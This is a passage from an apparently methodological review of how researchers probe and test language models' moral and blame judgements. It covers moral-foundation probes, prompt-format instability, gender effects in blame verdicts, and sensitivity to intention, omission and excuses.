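However, the separation was modest. A typical base model ranked a loyalty post above a baseline post 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Loyalty was the weakest foundation, and the strongest, authority, reached 61%. These numbers may be slightly too high because Yu and colleagues chose the best layer using the same posts, which is a version of the third mistake described above. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers on average.

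The care foundation was separate from loyalty in most models, which suggests that cruelty and betrayal are at least partly distinct. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models. A researcher building a betrayal probe therefore has more reason to worry about confusing "She betrayed the commander" with "She disobeyed the commander" than with "She hurt the commander".

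The features they found for care raise a problem similar to the one with the raffle. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, some respond to descriptions of physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Both kinds relate to a victim's state and could be active when nobody has done anything wrong. A feature for bullying and coercion in Qwen2.5-7B comes closer to representing cruelty as something a person does.

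Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six foundations, using the sentence pairs that include "betrayed" and "greeted". The weights of each probe define a direction. In the middle layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between these directions was 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At one of those layers, the cosine between care and loyalty was 0.25.

This looks like a general moral signal combined with something specific to each foundation. But each probe learned only to separate its own foundation from neutral sentences, not to separate one foundation from another, such as betrayal from cruelty. Nearly perfect accuracy for all six therefore shows only that each foundation differs from neutral content, such as greeting someone. Reblitz-Richardson also used an algorithm to group the moral sentences by their hidden states in a 7-billion-parameter model,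 and the groups had almost no relation to the foundations (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

Wording could also explain why the directions differ. Each comes from only 32 pairs, so the care and loyalty probes were trained on different verbs and situations. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions from 30 published vignettes and compared them with the originals in the larger model. The two versions had a cosine of 0.17 for loyalty and 0.19 for care. Within the original dataset, different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method, though at another layer. Low agreement is expected with just five vignettes per foundation, but it leaves unclear how much of the difference between "loyalty" and "care" comes from the particular sentences.

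The best evidence that the directions carry some information about their foundations in new texts comes from moral dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on scenarios in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Most of each dilemma's direction lay outside the plane of its own two foundations, but about 12% lay within it, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations.

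### Is the shared signal moral or emotional?

Reblitz-Richardson also trained six probes for non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, about a twentieth of the figure for the moral probes. This shows that six probes built this way do not necessarily share a direction.

It doesn't show that the shared direction is moral. Tense and topic have little to do with each other, so nobody would expect their probes to agree. The moral sentences have an obvious property in common apart from morality, which is that most are more emotional than their neutral partners. If every probe picks up the same emotional component of length a, and the rest of each direction is unrelated to the others, then the cosine between any two directions of length 1 is

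cosine = a²

A cosine of 0.26 requires a to be about 0.51, so an emotion component about half the length of each direction would be enough to explain the whole result.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and says the missing control is a set of pairs that differ in emotion but have no moral content. One could train six probes on emotional topics such as illness, bereavement, accidents, storms, lost matches and prizes. If the average cosine between these probes were also near 0.26, the shared signal would probably be emotion. If it were near zero, the moral interpretation would be much stronger.

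Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone of their scenarios with VADER, a program that scores text from −1 to 1 using a list of positive and negative words. The foundations were not uniformly more negative than the social norms, so negative tone alone can't explain all their results. But the average score was −0.07 for care and +0.21 for loyalty, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. Some of the distance between cruelty and betrayal could therefore be a difference in emotional tone.

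The raffle pairs are the closest thing so far to the missing control, since they are good or bad for someone without being moral. These pairs engaged the same heads as judged conduct, which makes the emotional explanation more plausible, although Liga and colleagues used other models and measured something else. They also found some evidence against that explanation, using 73 pairs in which the changed word has no emotional tone of its own, such as "with" and "without". In two Llama models, neurons selected for moral content still affected the moral verdict more than other neurons did, though they account for only a few per cent of it.

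The two studies of foundations are broadly compatible with the 14-model result. A model can represent an act as a betrayal and still judge it with the same heads it uses for a rude guest. Liga and colleagues reach a similar view, and note that earlier studies found moral content in directions and features but not in dedicated components.

The studies do differ on how distinct morality is from other kinds of judgement, largely because they used different controls. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral sentences with grammar and tense but not with rudeness or carelessness. Yu and colleagues included social norms but subtracted them, which removes whatever moral and social breaches have in common. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from worse to better moral acts and another from worse to better normative acts, and the two had a cosine similarity between 0.72 and 0.94.

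The twin method would make a fairer test of betrayal and cruelty, because it keeps the people and the situation the same. "He tormented his business partner" and "He betrayed his business partner" describe different wrongs within the same relationship. Researchers could first ask people to rate many such pairs for severity and emotional tone, then use the ratings to match the two sides. If a classifier could still separate them when tested on verbs and relationships it wasn't trained on, that would be good evidence that the model distinguishes the two wrongs themselves.

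## Asking the model who is at fault, and asking again in other words

Most people who want to know whom a model blames ask it, which also works when outsiders can't inspect the model's hidden states. But the answer is good evidence of a judgement only if it stays the same when the question changes in ways unrelated to blame. For example, a model that blames whichever of Anna and Mary comes first in the list of answers is responding to the order of the names.

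### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

Some of the clearest failures come from a task about self-driving cars. A car's brakes fail, and the model chooses between "Case 1" and "Case 2", in which different people or animals die. Takemoto (2024) used such scenarios to compare models' preferences with people's. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment and found that the scenarios were unbalanced. Choosing "Case 1" meant sparing pets over humans about three times as often as the reverse, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to prefer pets to humans.

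Oh and Demberg then generated balanced scenarios and gave them to four open models in 16 formats. Some formats replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", some reversed the order of the two outcomes, and others changed only the punctuation or the phrasing of the instructions. As a control, the researchers added easy choices, in which one outcome kills the pedestrians and the other spares them.

| Model | Answers changed by the new labels | Same answer in all 16 formats | Easy choices right, "Case 1/2" | Easy choices right, "(A)/(B)" |
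|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 0% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 0.01% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 1.3% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 12.6% | 99% | 94% |

A model that guessed would change its answer about half the time, so the smallest model did no better than guessing. When the options were labeled with letters, it tended to choose "(B)" even if that option killed everyone.

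Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason about complex moral choices. This may be too strong, since a model with no preference between two groups of victims could be swayed by almost anything, as an indifferent person might be. They also sampled the answers with some randomness and don't report how often a model changed its answer to an identical prompt.

The largest model's answers were stable for some scenarios and unstable for others. It gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6% of the scenarios, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the changes in each format had been independent of those in the others. It was most consistent when the choice was between more and fewer lives, or between humans and pets.

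For future studies, Oh and Demberg recommend balancing the options so that each attribute appears equally often in each position, testing several prompts, and reporting how much the results vary between them. Balancing matters for minimal sentences too. If the agent is always both the first name in the sentence and the first answer option, a model that always picks the first option will seem to blame the agent every time.

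### The same quarrel, told differently

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how models assign blame, whereas the car scenarios ask whom to spare. It uses 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. A fifth model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and the researchers counted how often the verdict changed.

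| Kind of change | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | Adding that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Replacing "I" with "the main person" | 24.3% |

When the models judged the unchanged post three times, their verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases. The effect of surface details is therefore no larger than chance variation, but the effect of point of view is clearly larger.

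Stability also depended on the original verdict. "No one at fault" changed in 54.0% of cases and "all at fault" in 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for "self at fault" and 8.9% for "other at fault". These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 12.4%. "Other at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so even if all the rest had changed at the lowest of the other three rates, the overall rate would be

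0.556 × 8.9% + 0.444 × 29.8% ≈ 18%

Elsewhere the paper also gives 30.2% for "no one at fault". The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but "other at fault" was clearly more stable. It was again the most stable verdict when the researchers changed the instructions instead of the story.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the pattern to ambiguity. A model's verdict was more likely to flip after a rewrite if the model had already given varying verdicts on the post. In one post, a man's girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine, and he questions her request for a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models at first blamed no one, but those three blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question.

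This pattern matters for the control sentences in a probe of blame, such as "The toddler broke the vase", where the right answer is that nobody is to blame. If "no one" is an unstable verdict in short sentences too, the model's answers will vary more on the controls than on the sentences about killings, and an average over both will hide the difference.

### Which changes are neutral?

A change of viewpoint is meant to keep the facts the same, so a consistent judge should give the same verdict. But as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge, such rewrites can subtly change how active or deliberate a person seems. The answer labels also changed, from the forum's own, such as "NTA" for "Not the Asshole", to new ones such as "Main_At_Fault" for the rewritten posts. Since new labels alone changed many answers in the car scenarios, some of the 24.3% probably comes from the labels. Testing the original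 posts with the new labels would show how much.

Persuasive additions are less neutral because they give the model new information. A narrator who adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" admits a pattern, and a fair judge could blame them more for it. Friends' opinions are weaker evidence but not worthless. Even adding a bare claim of innocence can change the evidence. Such claims raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. This effect may not be irrational, because in one of the published examples the rewrite also deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", and people who show no remorse often get more blame.

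A model that changes its verdict after a persuasive addition has not necessarily made a mistake. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses such cues in both directions, which makes them more informative. For a minimal sentence in which Anna harms Mary, a researcher could add "Most people blame Anna" to one version and "Most people blame Mary" to another. If the first addition moves the answer much more than the second, the model is easier to push towards blaming the agent than towards blaming the patient.

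Changing the instructions adds no evidence about the quarrel, yet asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate text that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions affect verdicts more than anything else they varied. But they tested the instruction changes on a sample with equal numbers of the four verdicts. That sample contains far more unstable cases than the full set, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

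Removing the instructions had the largest effect. Models that received only the story blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2%, and often gave advice with no verdict. Another model sorted these free answers into categories, but it matched human raters only about half the time, so part of the change may be sorting error. It was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether an answer blamed the narrator at all.

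Letting a model reason at length before answering barely made its verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without it.

### When the other person is a woman

Gender also changes verdicts, though it is irrelevant to most quarrels. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from the same forum, each involving one other party and with at least 70% agreement among human commenters. GPT-4o rewrote each post so that the narrator and the other party appeared in all four gender combinations. Four models judged whether the narrator was at fault, and the table shows how often the answer was yes.

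| Model | Man against man | Man against woman | Woman against man | Woman against woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen 32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% |

Each column heading lists the narrator first. Changing the narrator from a man to a woman has little effect on how much blame the narrator gets, but changing the other party to a woman increases it in every model. One narrator refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree will justify the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

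Overall, 5% to 19% of the paired comparisons produced different verdicts, and 64% to 73% of these changes favoured women. Some of the changes must be due to chance, since the models did not always repeat their own verdicts, but chance should favour men as often as women. The share favouring women was 53% to 62% when only the narrator's gender changed and 70% to 84% when only the other party's did.

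Sharma and colleagues also express the effect as odds. A female other party multiplied the odds of blaming the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2, while a female narrator reduced them by 9% to 52%. The 9.2 is for GPT-5 mini, whose blame rate across all posts rose from 14% to 23%, less than a doubling of the odds. The 9.2 is higher because it estimates the effect on an individual post, after allowing for how blameworthy each story already seems. The overall difference is much smaller because most posts are so one-sided that gender doesn't change the verdict.

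The "women-are-wonderful" effect in the title is people's tendency, known from earlier psychology, to evaluate women more favourably than men. The models judged only the narrator, but the other party's gender had a larger effect on their judgements than the narrator's. The models assigned more blame for the same conduct when it affected a woman. Sharma and colleagues reject the explanation that models are simply lenient towards the women they judge, because such leniency would not explain the effect of the other party's gender.

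Changing one partner's gender also changes whether a couple is same-sex, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts about other relationships. The effect of a female other party was smaller but remained in all four models, and the effect of a female narrator remained significant in three.

This means that leniency towards the narrator can't be the whole explanation, but leniency towards women in both roles still could be. When the models rated the other party from 1 to 10, they rated women as 0.34 to 0.55 points less responsible for the conflict than men, and as more reasonable and more harmed. A model that excuses the woman's part in a conflict may blame the narrator more as a result. The verdicts can't settle this because "everyone is at fault" counted as blaming the narrator, so they don't show how much blame the other party received. People didn't judge the rewritten posts,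 so it is also unclear whether the models are more biased than the forum's users.

### What to vary in a three-word sentence

The gender results complicate role swaps in minimal sentences. Swapping the names in "Adam betrayed Anna" changes who did it, but also makes the agent female and the victim male. In the forum posts, both changes reduced blame. GPT-5 mini blamed 23% of men in conflict with a woman but only 13% of women in conflict with a man. A drop in the agent's score after such a swap could therefore be mistaken for poor tracking of roles. Swaps between two women or two men avoid this problem, and comparing them with mixed pairs measures the effect of gender separately.

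Sentences in which the blame is obvious may also hide a bias. If a model always blames the killer in "Adam killed Anna", changing the victim to Tom can't change its answer much. Verbs like "neglected" and "betrayed" leave more room for a difference, and so does asking for a graded score instead of a choice between two names. Asking about each person separately would also show whether the model blames the agent more when the victim is a woman, or blames the victim less.

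The answer format can bias a model's answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's preferences for a position, a label, the word "yes" or "no", and a particular verdict. A model that answers "yes" to "Is Anna to blame?" might also answer "yes" to "Is Mary to blame?", so researchers should ask both.

For a choice between names, the same averaging as in the pronoun task separates blame from position. Here s₁ is the agent's score against the patient when the question lists the agent first, and s₂ is that score when it lists the patient first:

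preference for the agent = ½ (s₁ + s₂)

preference for the first answer = ½ (s₁ − s₂)

If s₁ is 3 and s₂ is −1, the model chose the first answer both times. Its preference for the first answer is 2, but its preference for the agent is 1, which looks like a correct judgement. Counterbalancing removes the effect of position from the average, but it doesn't make the individual answers reliable.

This is why a study should report the spread across questions as well as the average. Suppose a model blames the agent in 90% of all prompts. It might do so about 90% of the time for each of five questions, or every time for four of them and half the time for the fifth. In the second case, the fifth question fails completely, and a researcher who used only that question would reach the opposite conclusion.

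Four gender combinations, two answer orders, two kinds of label and three wordings of the question make 48 prompts per verb, which is manageable for sentences this short. The researcher can then report the average, the result for the worst wording, and the share of verbs that get the same answer in all 48 versions. That share tends to fall as researchers add versions, so the number of versions should be given with it. Repeating some prompts unchanged shows how much of the variation in answers is due to chance.

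### Are short sentences more stable than long stories?

The posts in the gender study average around 350 words and mostly concern everyday quarrels, told by someone with an interest in the verdict. "Anna killed Mary" has no such narrator, and its culprit is much more obvious. The sentence resembles the easy choices in the car task, which the 70-billion-parameter model nearly always got right, so a recent model will probably name Anna in almost any format.

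On the other hand, gender could matter more in minimal sentences than in the long posts, because a short sentence gives a model less to base its judgement on. A long post includes the facts of the quarrel, while "Adam neglected Anna" contains little more than a verb and two gendered names. None of these three studies tested such sentences or the leading models of 2026, so their effect sizes don't carry over to a minimal-sentence probe.

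Larger models were more stable in the car task. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise reports that more capable models were less affected by emotional wording. But GPT-5 mini responded more one-sidedly to the other party's gender than the other three models did, so greater capability may not remove every kind of instability.

### When a changed answer is not a mistake

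People's judgements aren't perfectly stable either. Grammar affected how much readers blamed Mrs. Smith for the toppled candle, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that human moral judgements also shift with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) says that people's judgements also depend on emotional salience and on how close the people involved are. A model that never responded to these factors would be unlike the people whose judgements it is supposed to reproduce.

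Some rewordings also change the meaning. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if readers may legitimately understand the paraphrases differently. The paper therefore uses negation, because the correct relation between the answers is known in advance. A model that agrees Anna should be blamed must disagree that she should not be blamed.

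This reply is convincing for changes of viewpoint and grammar, but not for changes of label, because responsibility for a death doesn't depend on whether the answer is called "Case 1" or "(A)". A bias also doesn't become morally relevant because people share it. If people also blame a man more for betraying a woman than for betraying a man, a model that does the same imitates people well, but its score still depends partly on the victim's gender.

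Models and people also don't always shift in the same places. In the study of emotional wording, positive emotions led the models to judge acts more acceptable and negative emotions led them to judge acts less acceptable, reversing up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. People showed no such systematic shift. The comparison with people therefore has to use the same sentences and the same changes, because general evidence that framing affects people can't justify a particular shift in a model.

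A model fails just as seriously if its answers stay the same when they should change. People consider it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models rated the two as about equally moral. A model that named the agent of every sentence as the one at fault, regardless of what the agent did or why, would pass all the stability tests above without judging responsibility.

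## Whether blame follows intention, causation and omission

Anna deserves less blame for killing Mary by accident than for killing her on purpose. Researchers can test whether a model makes such distinctions by changing one relevant fact at a time and checking whether its answer changes accordingly.

### Stories from 24 psychology papers

Psychologists have tested people this way for decades, and models can read the same stories. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 206 stories from 24 papers. Readers judge whether someone or something caused an outcome in 144 of them, and whether an act was morally permissible in the other 62. The researchers collected 25 yes-or-no answers per story. Two experts then labelled the factors present in each story, such as whether the agent knew what would happen, whether she acted or failed to act, and whether the harm was avoidable.

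In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. People tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break, even though Suzy's weight was as necessary as his. The broken rule affects whom they see as the cause, even before anyone asks them about blame.

Nie and colleagues first measured overall agreement, sorting the answers to each story into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". GPT-4 did best, matching people on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. However, a model that called every moral story ambiguous would have matched people on 47%, because people were divided on 29 of the 62.

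The more useful measure compares models and people on one factor at a time:

effect of a factor = average P(yes) in stories with it − average P(yes) in stories without it

For people, an abnormal event raised the probability of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points compared with a normal one. The effect was even larger for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, which also had the second-highest overall agreement on the causal stories. That overall score doesn't show that the model gave more weight to departures from what usually happens than to broken rules, while people do the reverse. In the moral stories, people object more to harm that is a means to an end than to harm that is a side effect, and no model clearly showed that preference.

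Some of these differences could have come from models misreading the stories, so Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain some of their mistaken answers. A small model, text-curie-001, got the facts wrong in 8 of 10 causal stories. GPT-4 got the facts right in all 20 of its stories but still disagreed with people.

The formula compares different stories, so those with avoidable harm may also differ from those with inevitable harm in their victims, stakes or length. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* by writing eight versions of each story. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, so residents temporarily lose the use of it. In another, they would have lost the park anyway because of a city mandate.

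People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all rated the act as less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was avoidable or was a means to the goal. In the older stories, GPT-4 and some other models had shown no clear preference about means and side effects. One possible reason is that the new stories were more closely matched, though the questions and prompts also differed.

Neither study measures judgments of blame. An act can be impermissible even if the person who did it has a good excuse, so these results show that models respond to some of the facts that matter for blame, but not that they weigh those facts as a judgment of blame requires.

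### Two people fail to lift a box

In *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba directly about blame. Each prompt described two contestants who tried to lift a box together. It gave each contestant's strength (the most force he could exert), effort (the share of that strength he used) and resulting force. The model then rated from 0 to 10 how much blame or credit each contestant deserved.

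In one scenario, the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. Contestant A exerts 20% effort and contributes a force of 1, while B exerts 60% effort and contributes 3. Their combined force is 4, so the box stays on the ground.

The researchers compared the answers with seven theories of how people assign responsibility. In the simplest theories, a contestant is more to blame the less force, or the less effort, he actually contributed. In others, blame depends on what he could have done. With B's force fixed at 3, A needed an effort of at least 40%. Of the 80 higher levels open to him, from 21% to 100%, 61 would have been enough, so his chance of changing the outcome is 76%. B needed at least 80%, and 21 of his 40 higher levels would have been enough, so his chance is 53%.

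People's answers fit an "ensemble" theory best, which combines actual effort with both contestants' chances:

blame = ½ [(1 − effort) + ½ (own chance + 1 − partner's chance)]

This gives A a blame score of 0.71 and B a score of 0.39. A also gets more blame under the theory based on force, because he contributed less, so this scenario can't show which theory a model follows.

Giving two people unequal strengths can separate judgments based on force from judgments based on effort. Suppose A and B fail to lift a box that weighs 6. A has a strength of 2 and tries as hard as he can, while B has a strength of 10 but uses only 30% of it, so A contributes 2 and B contributes 3. A judge who looks at force blames A more, although A could not have contributed more, while a judge who looks at effort and at what each could have done blames B.

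The table shows how closely five of the models followed the two theories, as correlations.

| Model | Force, failures | Ensemble, failures | Force, successes | Ensemble, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

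Force explained the answers best overall in seven of the ten models. Larger models' answers about failures were closer to people's, but most of these models still followed force more closely than the ensemble.

GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model gave more blame to the contestant who had contributed more. Perhaps they were rating how much each contestant had done, regardless of the outcome, which would produce sensible credit judgments but reverse the blame judgments.

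Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have become a success than the reverse. The table is also consistent with another explanation. For successes, the two theories seem to make similar predictions, since every model that follows one closely also follows the other. A model that considered only force would then match human judgments when it gives credit and differ from them only when it assigns blame. The scenarios about failure are therefore the more informative test, and they are also closer to sentences about harm.

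These models are at least two years old, and newer ones may do better. But the mistake is worth looking for because, in Malle and colleagues' account, blame depends partly on whether the person could have prevented the harm. Judgments of neglect depend almost entirely on this.

### Responsible for the drinking, the disease or the missing kidney?

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested how 12 newer models from five families judge patients whose habits may have made them ill. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In each story, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits and gets the kidney because patient B drank heavily, smoked, used drugs or ate badly. The models then rated from 1 to 5 how responsible B was for the habit, for the disease and for going without a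 transplant.

On the habit, models and people gave almost the same average answer, 4.43 and 4.42 respectively. The human answers come from an earlier study of the same stories. On the disease and the missing transplant, models that reasoned before answering gave answers close to people's, but the other models assigned less responsibility, especially for the transplant.

So "Is B responsible?" is an incomplete question, because the answer depends on what B might be responsible for. Two further results support this, since in each a new fact mainly changed the judgments it was relevant to. When B had given up the habit after the diagnosis, models and people held B less responsible for the disease and the missing transplant, but hardly less for the habit itself. When the treatment was a hip replacement, where smoking complicates recovery but doesn't cause the underlying disease, the models held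 the smoker much less responsible for the disease, but still highly responsible for smoking.

A question about a minimal sentence needs to specify what the person might be responsible for. "Is Anna responsible?" could refer to the killing, Mary's death or the prison sentence that followed. "Is Anna responsible for Mary's death?" is clearer, though it could still be about either cause or blame.

Changing the word to "fault" also seemed to matter. Hosseini and colleagues report that models were much less willing than people to say it was B's own fault that B got no kidney. They conclude that models accept the causal part of blame but resist the evaluative part. That may be right, but the question about fault belonged to a different set of stories and used a scale from 1 to 7, so the wording alone may not explain the difference.

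Models and people disagreed most about who should get the kidney. People gave it to patient A in 67.6% of cases, reasoning models in 9.4% and other models in 24.7%. Most configurations nearly always chose to allocate it at random. Models also rated deciding by patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9).

Someone can consistently think that a drinker is responsible for his disease and that a hospital shouldn't use organs to punish people, and the paper notes that there is no consensus on the matter. In their reasoning traces, models that had rated B highly responsible mostly acknowledged B's responsibility, then set it aside in the name of fairness. If a researcher designing a probe infers blame from what a model would do to someone, such as deny help or recommend a sentence, they will miss judgements of blame that the model doesn't act on.

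### Not knowing as an excuse

The kidney stories also varied what patient B knew. B either knew that the habit could damage the kidneys, didn't know but could easily have found out, or didn't know and had no easy way to find out. The models assigned similar responsibility in the first two cases and much less in the third. They assigned about as little responsibility to a patient who had received wrong advice as to one who had no access to information, whether the advice came from a person or an AI agent.

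Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have known better, and the models correctly applied this distinction. Human participants didn't, as their answers barely changed across the three conditions.

Beliefs and desires explained most of the variation in Cushman's blame ratings, so people probably do care what someone knew. Participants may not have believed that an adult could be unaware of the risks of heavy drinking. Either way, a model that responds to a relevant excuse here can agree less with the human data as a result. Researchers should therefore report both how well a model's judgments correlate with people's and whether it responds sensibly to excuses.

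### Harm by doing nothing

People judge harm through action more harshly than equal harm through inaction, a tendency known as omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. The models' answers also depended on whether a given choice was expressed as "yes" or "no". 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The models tended to answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

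*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test, with 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live answers "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" twice means doing nothing in both versions, although the deer lives in the first and dies in the second.

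| Model | Did nothing in both | Intervened in both | Chose the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The eight models in the main test did nothing in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time, depending on the model. In each of three families, the larger model did so less often. Asking the models to think step by step, or to state a moral principle first, reduced this rate on average but also made some models intervene in both versions more often.

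These rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was about 30% on those dilemmas and about 12% on the rest.

A more serious problem is that "no" always means doing nothing in this test, so a model that prefers the word "no" gets the same score as one that prefers inaction. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a preference of 0.70 for the word "no", where 1 is the maximum. Asking half of the questions as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help separate the two preferences.

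These dilemmas test what the model would do or advise, not how much it blames someone else for failing to act. A model that gives cautious advice might well harshly blame a father who let his child starve.

In Fränken and colleagues' omission versions, Noor's colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't prevent it. Neither GPT-4 nor Claude 2 clearly judged this differently from Noor renovating the park herself. People didn't show the expected leniency towards omissions either. If anything, they judged the omission slightly less permissible, by 0.08 on the scale of the analysis (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15), although the paper describes the effect as not credible. All the harms in this experiment were mild, and failing to stop a colleague is unlike failing to care for a child, so the result can't establish how models judge neglect. No published study appears to have compared how much models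 blame people for serious harm caused by action and by neglect in sentences this short.

### "Neglected" and "did not feed"

"The father did not feed the child" only reports something that didn't happen. It is true if the mother fed the child, if the child had to fast before an operation or if there was no food in the house. "The father neglected the child" excludes such innocent explanations, because a writer who chooses "neglected" has already judged that he failed in his duty without a good excuse.

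A model that blames the father for neglect may therefore be repeating the verb's verdict without being able to reach it from the facts. To test that, a researcher can remove the verdict and supply the facts:

| Sentence | What changes | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|
| The father did not feed the baby all day. | (baseline) | high |
| The babysitter did not feed the baby all day. | a different duty | high |
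| The neighbour did not feed the baby all day. | no duty | little or none |
| The father, who was in a coma, did not feed the baby all day. | no ability | none |
| The father, who was on the sofa, did not feed the baby all day. | ability confirmed | high |

The neighbour is the most useful case because only one ordinary noun changes. In both sentences, the baby goes hungry and the subject does nothing, so a judge who considers only force or only the baby's hunger can't distinguish the father from the neighbour. The difference is that feeding the baby was the father's job. Nearly everyone on earth failed to feed this baby, but people pick out the one who broke a rule, as they do with Billy on the merry-go-round.

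The sentence with the coma tests ability instead. It adds an unpleasant word, so a model that follows tone should judge it more harshly than the baseline, while a model that follows responsibility should excuse the father.

A model could still pass the comparison with the neighbour by word association, because texts about hungry babies mention fathers more often than neighbours. Giving the neighbour the duty instead would help to rule this out, as in "The neighbour, who was looking after the baby while the father was at sea, did not feed the baby all day." The model should now blame the neighbour.

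### One addition at a time

The same method works for actions. "Anna killed Mary" is a good first example because each of the usual excuses can be stated in a few words. The table gives the answers that a judge of responsibility should give, based on the psychological account of blame above rather than on an experiment with these sentences.

| Sentence | Did Anna cause the death? | Anna's blame | Anyone else to blame? |
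|---|---|---|---|
| Anna killed Mary. | yes | high | no |
| Anna killed Mary on a Tuesday. | yes | high | no |
| Anna killed Mary by accident. | yes | lower | no |
| Anna killed Mary on orders from Tom. | yes | somewhat lower | Tom |
| Anna killed Mary against orders from Tom. | yes | high | no |
| Anna killed Mary in self-defence. | yes | little or none | Mary, for attacking her |
| Anna killed Mary, who was acting in self-defence. | yes | high | no |

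On its own, a drop in blame after "by accident" is weak evidence that blame follows intention. "Accident" often appears in texts that excuse somebody, so the drop could reflect only that word association. The pairs at the bottom of the table control for this. Both sentences about self-defence contain the phrase "in self-defence", but it excuses Anna in one and makes her conduct worse in the other. A model that reacts to the phrase alone will lower her blame in both. The sentences with "on orders" and "against orders" provide the same check by changing one word.

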